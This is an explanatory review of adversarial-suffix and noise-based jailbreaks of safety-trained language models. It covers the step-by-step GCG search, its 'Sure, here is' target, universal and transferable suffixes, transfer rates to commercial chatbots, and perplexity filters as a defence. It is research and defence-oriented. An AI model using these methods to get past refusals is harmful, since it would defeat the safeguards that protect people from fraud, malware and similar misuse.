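# Adversarial suffixes and noise-based jailbreaks of aligned language models, and what defences must withstand

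## What these attacks are and how they are scored

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that a user adds after a request to make a safety-trained language model answer when it would otherwise refuse. Random noise in the request itself, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, can have the same effect. Both are jailbreaks, the general name for inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Developers rely partly on refusals to keep models from helping with fraud, malware or weapons, so an easy way round them is a security problem. Automatic attacks became reliable in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Researchers then developed defences, followed by attacks adapted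 to those defences.

### From tokens to refusals

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text such as a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "She poured the tea into the", most of the probability might go to "cup" and a little to "pot". The software that runs the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If $x_{1:n}$ stands for the tokens so far, the probability of a whole continuation of $H$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

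$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The software can either always pick the most likely token, which gives the same reply every time, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. When tokens are drawn at random, the model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

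Before a chatbot's model processes a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template: a system prompt with the developer's instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes its reply after the last marker. On a hosted service, the user controls only the message. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that an attacker cannot remove the system prompt, alter the template or write the first words of the reply.

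A model trained only on web text will continue almost anything. Developers then fine-tune it, for instance by rewarding replies that human raters prefer, and this often leaves the model with what Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call a refusal mechanism, which identifies harmful requests and declines them. The training makes "I can't help with that" a likely opening after a harmful request and "Sure, here is" an unlikely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token of the reply has a 0.97 probability of being "I" and a 0.001 probability of being "Sure". Every token in the message affects those probabilities, including tokens that mean nothing to a person. An attacker who finds twenty tokens that raise the probability of "Sure" to 0.6 will get a compliant opening more often than not.

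### Kinds of jailbreak and kinds of attacker

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts jailbreaks into seven types by mechanism. One type, which includes GCG, uses the model's probabilities or internal signals to choose an input step by step, and typically produces an adversarial suffix. "Shuffle" attacks make surface edits, such as reordering tokens or inserting separators and spaces, that leave the meaning clear to a person but change how the model processes the text. When these edits are random rather than optimised, the attack is a noise-based jailbreak. "Strategy" attacks use readable persuasion, such as a false persona or a harmful task presented as a legitimate procedure. They are a useful contrast to the other two because a filter that looks for strange text would not catch them. The types can overlap. For example, one attack that Boreiko and colleagues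 tested puts the request inside a fixed template and then adds an optimised suffix.

In all of these attacks, the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, by contrast, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that jailbreaks usually aim at harmful content, while injections aim at private data or unauthorised actions such as sending emails. The same search methods can be used for both, so some defences and some tests cover the two together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards institute NIST, covers direct and indirect prompt injection as well as misuse. According to the OECD, it also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

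Suffix attacks depend heavily on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. GCG needs these gradients. A black-box attacker can only send messages and see the responses. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, since some services also reveal token probabilities and others return only text.

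A white-box method can still threaten a closed model if its strings transfer, meaning that a string found on one model also works on another. Transfer is separate from universality. A universal string works on many requests, including ones the attacker did not use to find it, but it may work on only one model.

Tests of defences can be static or adaptive. A static test runs fixed, known attack strings against the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. For example, a defence that blocks gibberish will look excellent in a static test that uses old gibberish strings, but an adaptive attacker will search for strings that read smoothly enough to pass. Nasr and colleagues point out that running GCG afresh against a defended model is not an adaptive test unless someone has changed GCG to suit the defence.

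### Perplexity

The usual measure of how strange a text looks is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n})=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})}\right)^{1/n}$$

or, in words, the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a typical token in the text, averaged geometrically. Take "The dog barked loudly" as four tokens and suppose a model gives them the probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. The product is 0.0001, its inverse is 10,000, and the fourth root of that is 10. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens each time. Now take four unrelated fragments with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.0001. The product is $10^{-16}$ and the perplexity is 10,000.

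Perplexity values depend on the model used to calculate them, so they mean little on their own. A perplexity filter blocks messages that score above a set threshold. Instead of using a large model, Boreiko and colleagues count how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a collection of a trillion tokens. On their scale, over windows of eight tokens, a threshold of 38,276 lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

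The remaining 0.1% is the filter's false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks. The equivalent for a model that refuses too readily is the share of harmless requests it declines. At 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would turn away a thousand of them. Any claim about a defence needs to include this rate, because a system can resist every attack by refusing everything.

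### Attack success rate and HarmBench

The standard score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. For $n$ requests $q_i$ and replies $r_i$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(r_i,q_i)$$

where $J$ is the judge: a person, a rule or a model that returns 1 if the reply counts as a harmful answer to the request and 0 if it does not.

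Early papers used their own requests and judges. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in earlier work and built HarmBench to replace them. It has become a common test set; Nasr and colleagues still used it for jailbreaks in October 2025. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to harassment, of which 400 involve only text and 110 include an image. A hundred of the 510 are for developing attacks and defences. The other 410 are for testing, and the rules forbid tuning methods on them. HarmBench also fixes reply length at 512 tokens, because Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length alone could change the scores of older, phrase-matching judges by up to 30%.

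HarmBench includes its own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set, against 70% for a rule based on refusal phrases. An answer counts as harmful if it is a clear attempt at the harmful task, even if it consists of code with errors. This separates a model's willingness from its skill, which is sensible for comparing defences, but a high score on HarmBench does not show that the answers would have helped a criminal.

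*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) puts more weight on usefulness. It found that earlier scoring methods overstated the success of jailbreaks relative to human judgement, and that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make it less capable. The StrongREJECT rubric gives a refusal zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 on how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, and converts the ratings to a score of $(s+c-2)/8$. A reply rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625.

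The test requests can also be at fault. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) read ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, all taken from another study. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. Policies also change. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that some requests in an older test set succeed on newer models without any attack because current safety policies may no longer cover them.

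### How a judge's errors change the score

Suppose an attack obtains real harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests. The other 80 replies are refusals, garbled text or answers to some other question. A careful judge recognises 18 of the 20 successes and wrongly counts 4 of the 80 failures, and reports 22%. A lenient judge counts every reply that lacks a stock refusal phrase. It accepts all 20 successes and, say, 40 of the failures, and reports 60%. The attack is the same in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected score is

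$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

When the true rate is low, the second term dominates, and a weak attack can look strong on the judge's mistakes alone.

Using one judge throughout does not remove the problem, because its error rates can differ from one model or attack to the next. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet their expected scores are 46% and 60%. They also suspect that judge errors inflate the scores of gibberish suffixes more than those of other attacks, since a confused model may produce rambling replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

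Measurements on real attacks show gaps of this size. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG on 50 requests against three small open models and scored the results with three judges:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric | 18% | 34% | 28% |

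Nobody checked these judges against human labels in this setting, so we can't tell from the table which row is most accurate. The table does show how much a baseline matters, since by the rubric Vicuna answered 24% of the requests with no attack and GCG added only ten points.

Replacing one judge model with another can matter even more. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) used three small language models to judge whether a reply complied with the request. The success rate for an improved version of GCG was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. Each judge scored a separate run of the attack, so differences between runs may explain some of the gap. Individual mistakes are often crude. One model, asked for an advertisement that would have endangered children, wrote a safety warning to parents instead. A phrase-matching rule counted this as a jailbreak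 because the warning did not open with a standard refusal. Davis and colleagues propose a judge that infers the request from the reply alone and then compares it with the original. This reduced the gap from 82 percentage points to 12, but the judge missed many real successes.

Studies disagree about how accurate the better judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels on 400 replies, some of them from GCG attacks. HarmBench's judge was right 88.3% of the time, StrongREJECT's rubric 89.5%, and JADES, a method that splits each request into sub-questions, 92.3%, though JADES and that set of labels come from the same work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), with 6,642 human labels, puts the accuracy of four judges, including HarmBench's, close to chance. Part of the difference comes from its sample, which includes only replies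 that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful and so leaves out the easy refusals. The sample can't explain all of the difference, because Mu also tested the six judges on a set without refusals and they did much better than chance. However, those replies all came from one model, and none came from a suffix attack. The safest reading is that judges handle clear refusals well and are least dependable on the odd replies that suffixes and noise tend to produce. *LatentBreak* (2025) defends HarmBench's judge because success rates barely changed across three random seeds, but consistent results don't show that a judge is accurate, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

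Repeated attempts make judge errors worse, because each try is another chance for the judge to err. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and one success is enough, the chance of success within $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p=0.01$ that is 1% for one try and about 60% for ninety. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests a hundred times each, with no attack. Every request succeeded at least once under the refusal-phrase rule, half did under the StrongREJECT rubric, and about 42% did in an informal reading by hand. So an attack that takes many tries has to beat plain repetition before its success can be credited to its method. Repetition affects the scores of noise-based jailbreaks most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, which keeps sending randomly altered copies of a request, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison there, Best-of-N had the highest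 success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives.

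## How automatic search found a universal suffix (to July 2023)

Before July 2023, most working jailbreaks of chatbots were personas and scenarios that people wrote by hand. Attempts to automate writing them had largely failed, even though automatic attacks on other neural networks had worked well for about a decade. The standard target was an image classifier, a network that labels photographs. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. Repeating this soon makes the network mislabel the photograph, though a person may see no difference in it.

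Pixels suit this method because their values are almost continuous, so a brightness of 0.50 can become 0.51. Tokens are discrete, and an attacker can only swap one whole token for another. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a swap. The text attacks that led to GCG used gradients anyway, and differed mainly in how far they relied on them.

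### HotFlip, universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros as long as the alphabet with a single 1 in that character's place. Real inputs contain only zeros and ones, but an attacker can compute the gradient as if values in between were possible. Let $J$ be the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct topic less probability, and let $x^{(a)}$ be the vector's entry for character $a$. The estimated effect of changing $a$ to $b$ is then

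$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

The attacker can estimate the effect of every possible change at every position with one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. Measuring the effects exactly would require a separate forward pass for each change.

With a limit of 10% of an article's characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only mistakes made with at least 0.9 confidence. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Swapping whole words worked far less well. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer along with the classifier's, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms and found successful swaps for just 2% of the test sentences. Jailbreaks don't need this restriction because, as Zou and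 colleagues later pointed out, no added text makes a harmful answer acceptable. The attacker can therefore use any string.

HotFlip needed a new search for every article. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one string that would work on any input. They averaged the loss over a whole set of texts $t$ and searched for the added tokens $t_{adv}$ that minimised it:

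$$\min_{t_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},f(t_{adv};t))\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. Three added words reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another test, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. One added word made it label 99.4% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. That word had the strongest association with contradictions in the training data, so the attack had found a shortcut the model had learned.

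The same search also worked on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues found a six-token string of gibberish that led the 117-million-parameter version to write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same string had a 58% success rate on the 345-million-parameter version. They had therefore shown both universality and transfer four years before GCG. They also recognised the security problem that once someone has found a universal string, anyone can use it without access to the model's weights. However, GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse, so the attack had less to overcome.

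The next improvement came from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to find out what language models know without training them further, and had nothing to do with attacks. It searched for tokens that, when added to a film review, would make a model fill a blank with a word that revealed the review's sentiment. The resulting prompts were mostly nonsense to a reader, but with one of them the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a prompt written by a person.

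AutoPrompt uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. It picks one position in the prompt, takes the $k$ tokens with the best gradient estimates there, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best one. This requires $k$ extra forward runs per step, but a bad estimate no longer does much harm.

### Why the early attacks failed on chat models

By early 2023 the strongest search of this kind was ARCA, which Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They wrote that the problem is hard because very few prompts produce any given rare behaviour, the space of prompts is discrete, and each run of a large model takes a lot of computation. They also noted that gradient estimates get worse as the new token gets further from the old one. ARCA therefore averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens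 instead of using only the gradient at the current token. It found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities.

In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) tested ARCA under the conditions of a real chatbot. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message to make the model write a chosen toxic word or short phrase, but the chat template put its own marker between those tokens and the reply. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, a model without safety training, but only 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned as a chat assistant. GBDA, a rival method that optimises a probability for each token instead of choosing tokens directly, succeeded 1% of the time.

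These numbers could mean that fine-tuning had made Vicuna robust, or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of a passage, ran GPT-2 on each, and recorded an unlikely next token that at least one sequence had produced. They then tested whether the attacks could find any sequence that would produce that token. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5%. Because these attacks missed most solutions on GPT-2, which is an easy target, their failure on a harder target can't show that it is safe.

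Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept images, which reach the language model as vectors similar to those for tokens. An attacker can adjust an image almost continuously, so the old attack methods from image classification apply. The image attack made all four tested models produce the chosen toxic text every time. The right input could evidently steer the models, and the obstacle was finding one in text. The team conjectured that a better text search would succeed. About a month later, a group that included Carlini and Nasr published GCG, a text search that did.

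### The target and the loss

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. A model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. Carlini and colleagues had seen the same effect with toxic text. GCG does not target a particular harmful answer because a request may have many possible answers, and a suffix aimed at one of them would be no use for other requests. The target includes the restatement because "Sure" alone is too easy to obtain. A suffix containing an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" very likely but produce nothing harmful.

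Let $x_{1:n}$ be the whole input, including the chat template, the request and the suffix, and let $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ be the $H$ tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Suppose the model gives the target's three tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.0004, and the loss is 7.8. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.6, the product rises to 0.24 and the loss falls to 1.4. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to begin its reply with the target. One forward run can score the whole target because the software supplies the target's tokens instead of waiting for the model to write them.

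The attacker may change only the suffix, which is typically 20 tokens long. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. About 640,000 of them differ from the current suffix by a single token, and testing even these at every step would take far too long.

### One step of the search

GCG reduces those 640,000 swaps to a few hundred. In the set-up that Zou and colleagues used, a step goes as follows:

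1. At each of the 20 positions, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector of the current token. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative numbers. The 20 shortlists together contain 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered inputs and compute the exact loss.
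5. Keep the altered input with the lowest loss and start again from there.

An invented example shows why the fourth step is necessary. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "lamp", "river" and "stone", and the suffix is one word, currently "lamp", with the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0). The loss is 2.0 and the gradient is (0.4, −1.1, −0.3). The estimated change in loss from a swap is the new word's gradient entry minus the old word's, which is −1.1 − 0.4 = −1.5 for "river" and −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7 for "stone".

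| Word | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| river | −1.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| stone | −0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

By the gradient, "river" is clearly the better choice. In fact it makes the attack worse, and "stone" is the swap to keep.

The error arises because the gradient measures the slope only at "lamp". For example, the true loss might be $2-1.5t+2.1t^2$ for a blend of the two words with vector $(1-t,\,t,\,0)$, where $t$ is the fraction of "river". At $t=0.1$ the loss is 1.87, close to the 1.85 that the gradient predicts. But a prompt can contain only whole words, so the real swap is at $t=1$, where the curve has turned upwards and the loss is 2.6. A method that took the best estimate would choose "river", whereas GCG runs the model on both words and chooses "stone".

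The estimates are about this unreliable on real models. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of candidate tokens with their ranking by true loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. It rose to 0.285 with a penalty on tokens whose vectors lie far from the current one, which fits the earlier observation about distance. *ADAPT* (2026), a study of prompts that activate chosen features inside a language model, found that the tokens ranked highest by the gradient supplied more than their share of useful swaps. The other useful swaps were spread almost evenly through the middle of the ranking, so a shortlist based on the gradient misses many of them. The gradient is better than chance, but GCG depends heavily on testing many candidates.

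Like GCG, AutoPrompt tests its candidates, but it picks one position before each step and tries swaps only there, while GCG draws swaps from all 20 positions at once. Zou and colleagues called this a seemingly minor change and were surprised by how much it mattered. One likely reason is that a step limited to one position achieves little if the token there is already good.

### Many requests, several models, and the cost

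The procedure so far yields a suffix for one request on one model. To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests. If $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request, $p$ the shared suffix and $\mathcal{L}_j$ the loss for that request's own affirmative opening, the search minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_j(x^{(j)}\,\|\,p)$$

where the bars mean that the suffix follows the request. The gradients are summed in the same way, after scaling that stops any one request from dominating. The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them.

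If two models divide text into the same tokens, their gradients have the same length, so the search can add them together as it does with gradients from different requests. A suffix that has to work on several models at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one model.

Searching for a 20-token suffix for a single request takes 500 steps. Each step computes one gradient and evaluates the model on 512 candidates, for a total of 256,000 evaluations. A universal suffix takes more computation because each candidate must be evaluated separately for every request on every model. With 25 requests and two models, each of the final steps takes 25,600 evaluations. A university laboratory can easily run this search, and the attacker needs to run it only once. Researchers and, more recently, AI agents have since designed stronger searches.

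### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues wrote a test set, AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. In the string test, the attacker has to make the model write one exact text, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge who could make mistakes. In the request test, any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success, and deciding this sometimes took human judgement. The first two rows below cover 100 strings and 100 requests, with a separate search for each. In the last two rows, one suffix had to work in every case.

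| Test | AutoPrompt, Vicuna 7B | GCG, Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 7B | GCG, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Requests, each with its own suffix | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| 25 requests used in the search | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

The best-known of these results is GCG's success on 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna, but AutoPrompt succeeded on 95, so the result is better evidence of Vicuna's weakness than of GCG's advantage. The gap was much wider when the methods had to make Vicuna produce exact strings, which GCG did 88 times and AutoPrompt 25. The gap was also wider on Llama 2, which had more thorough safety training. GBDA and PEZ, which both use continuous optimisation, produced no exact strings on either model.

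The last row matters most for defenders because a suffix found with 25 requests worked on most of 100 others. On Llama 2, the shared suffix did better than suffixes made for individual requests. Perhaps a suffix that has to work on many requests acts on refusal in general, but this experiment can't confirm that.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had been attacking Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang, one of the researchers, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, their first commercial target. The team was surprised that it worked.

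For the full test, they prepared two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 new requests to five commercial models. In their introduction, Zou and colleagues give success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Their detailed results differ slightly from that summary and separate the models:

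| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request with "Sure, here's" added | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Success with any available suffix | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

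These are all 2023 models, several generations behind those of December 2026. The highest figures also come from repeated attempts, since the last row counts a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or a longer one made by joining them. PaLM-2 gave the attacker even more chances, because its replies varied and the researchers checked eight for each input. None of the three original suffixes reached 50% on its own on any of the five models. Each still succeeded far more often than the request alone, and the attacker needed no access to the target models' weights.

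Transfer to other models improved during the first half of a run and then began to decline, although the loss on the open models was still falling, so the suffix was probably overfitting to those models. Joining the suffixes into one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%. GPT-4 often failed to understand the long input and responded with requests for clarification.

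Zou and colleagues suspected that the rates on GPT-3.5 were high partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Researchers later proposed other explanations of transfer.

### Later tests of GCG

The suffixes work on fewer models than some readers expected from the word "universal" in the paper's title. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the transfer experiment on 13 open models, with three suffixes for each set of source models. They counted only the increase over the success rate without a suffix. Some suffixes transferred to models such as Guanaco 7B, but the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B did not work even on Llama 2 13B. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

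Developers had trained the resistant models on preferences between replies, whereas Vicuna and similar models had learned mainly by imitating example conversations. Direct attacks on the resistant models often failed as well. On Llama 2 13B, three suffixes found on that very model raised the success rate by an average of only four points. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate in the original test on Llama 2 7B, although the two tests used different models, requests and judges. Meade and colleagues chose more varied requests, because AdvBench is repetitive, and scored replies with a classifier instead of a list of phrases. They do not dispute that transferable suffixes exist, but they found that GCG does not produce them reliably, so the best suffix from a few runs makes a typical one seem more effective than it is.

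A model's size and age also seem to matter, though the evidence is less clean. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models and used GPT-4o as the judge. The success rate on AdvBench was 62.6% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for a Llama model with one billion and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to size, but the three models also come from different developers with different safety training. Their search was also much shorter than the original, with 200 steps of 100 candidates, or 20,000 evaluations instead of 256,000, so a longer search might succeed more often against GPT-OSS-20B.

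*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) tested GCG strings found on Qwen3-4B against seven other models, including newer commercial ones. The strings succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but only 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the test concerned prompt injection and the strings came from one small model instead of several. They do suggest that copying a suffix from an open model is no longer an easy way to attack a leading closed one.

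### Doubts about repair

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before they published it, and expected the exact strings in the paper to stop working. Blocking a known string is easy, but the search can produce others, and Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that attackers could make as many as they wanted in a short time. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told the newspaper, "There is no obvious solution." Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that the company was looking for ways to stop such attacks and that there was "more work to be done".

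On their project page, Zou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the weakness in language models, and that it might be inherent in deep learning. Their pessimism came from image classification. After ten years of work on the problem there, developers almost never used the best defences, which took a lot of computation, made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images and usually protected against only a narrow kind of attack. In the paper, they suggested looking for alternatives to the usual approach of training a model that can produce harmful content and then trying to repair it.

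In Zou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 resisted almost completely. This gave them some hope, but they were wary of reading much into it. Vicuna's link to ChatGPT might have made GPT-3.5 look unusually weak, and Claude's chat interface seemed to have a filter that blocked some messages before the model saw them. Attackers had beaten every such filter for images, and Zou and colleagues expected the same for text. They left open whether a developer could solve the problem by running the attack during training and teaching the model to refuse anyway, and whether the resulting model would still be as useful.

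## Filters that look for unnatural text (from August 2023)

The first defences against GCG acted on the user's message and left the model unchanged. A GCG suffix doesn't look like anything a person would type, so a service can try to detect it before the model replies, or rewrite the message so that the suffix stops working. Two groups tested these ideas within two months of GCG's publication.

### The perplexity of a whole message

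In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to make about 1,400 attack prompts and calculated the perplexity of each with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every prompt with a finished suffix scored above 200. They also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Most scored far lower than the attacks, but some scored ten times higher. The harmless prompts with high scores were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English.

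A single typo can make a perplexity filter block a harmless message. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was about 1,000, so a filter using it would have blocked the misspelled version.

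Attack prompts are usually longer than these false alarms, because the suffix comes after a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. On new data it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts. It caught none of 23 jailbreaks written by people, which had the same perplexity as ordinary text.

### Windows and thresholds

A filter that averages perplexity over a whole message can miss a suffix if the message is long. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 100,000. Because perplexity is a geometric average, the whole message scores $\sqrt{20\times 100{,}000}\approx 1{,}414$, and a threshold of 1,000 blocks it. With 60 tokens of ordinary text before the suffix instead of 20, the score falls to about 168 and the message passes. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short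 stretches of the message separately, since any stretch inside the suffix still scores about 100,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions on five open models, with ten-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. The filters therefore pass plain harmful requests, which the model should refuse anyway, and flag only text with higher perplexity.

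| Model | GCG success without a filter | GCG prompts that pass the whole-message filter | GCG prompts that pass the windowed filter | Harmless prompts blocked, whole message | Harmless prompts blocked, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 4% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
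| MPT 7B | 12% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 7% |

The filters caught nearly every attack but also blocked 6% to 9% of harmless instructions on average. Jain and colleagues thought this was far too many for a filter that rejects whatever it flags, and suggested using the filter to choose messages for further checks.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) nevertheless called perplexity filters particularly appealing for their low false positive rate, because legitimate messages are rarely improbable. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. AdvBench requests are short, plain English sentences, so a threshold based on them is strict. Boreiko and colleagues chose a looser threshold, with a 0.1% false positive rate, and it still stopped GCG suffixes in their original form. Their filter caught every suffix in their test set with eight-token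 windows but missed some with four-token windows.

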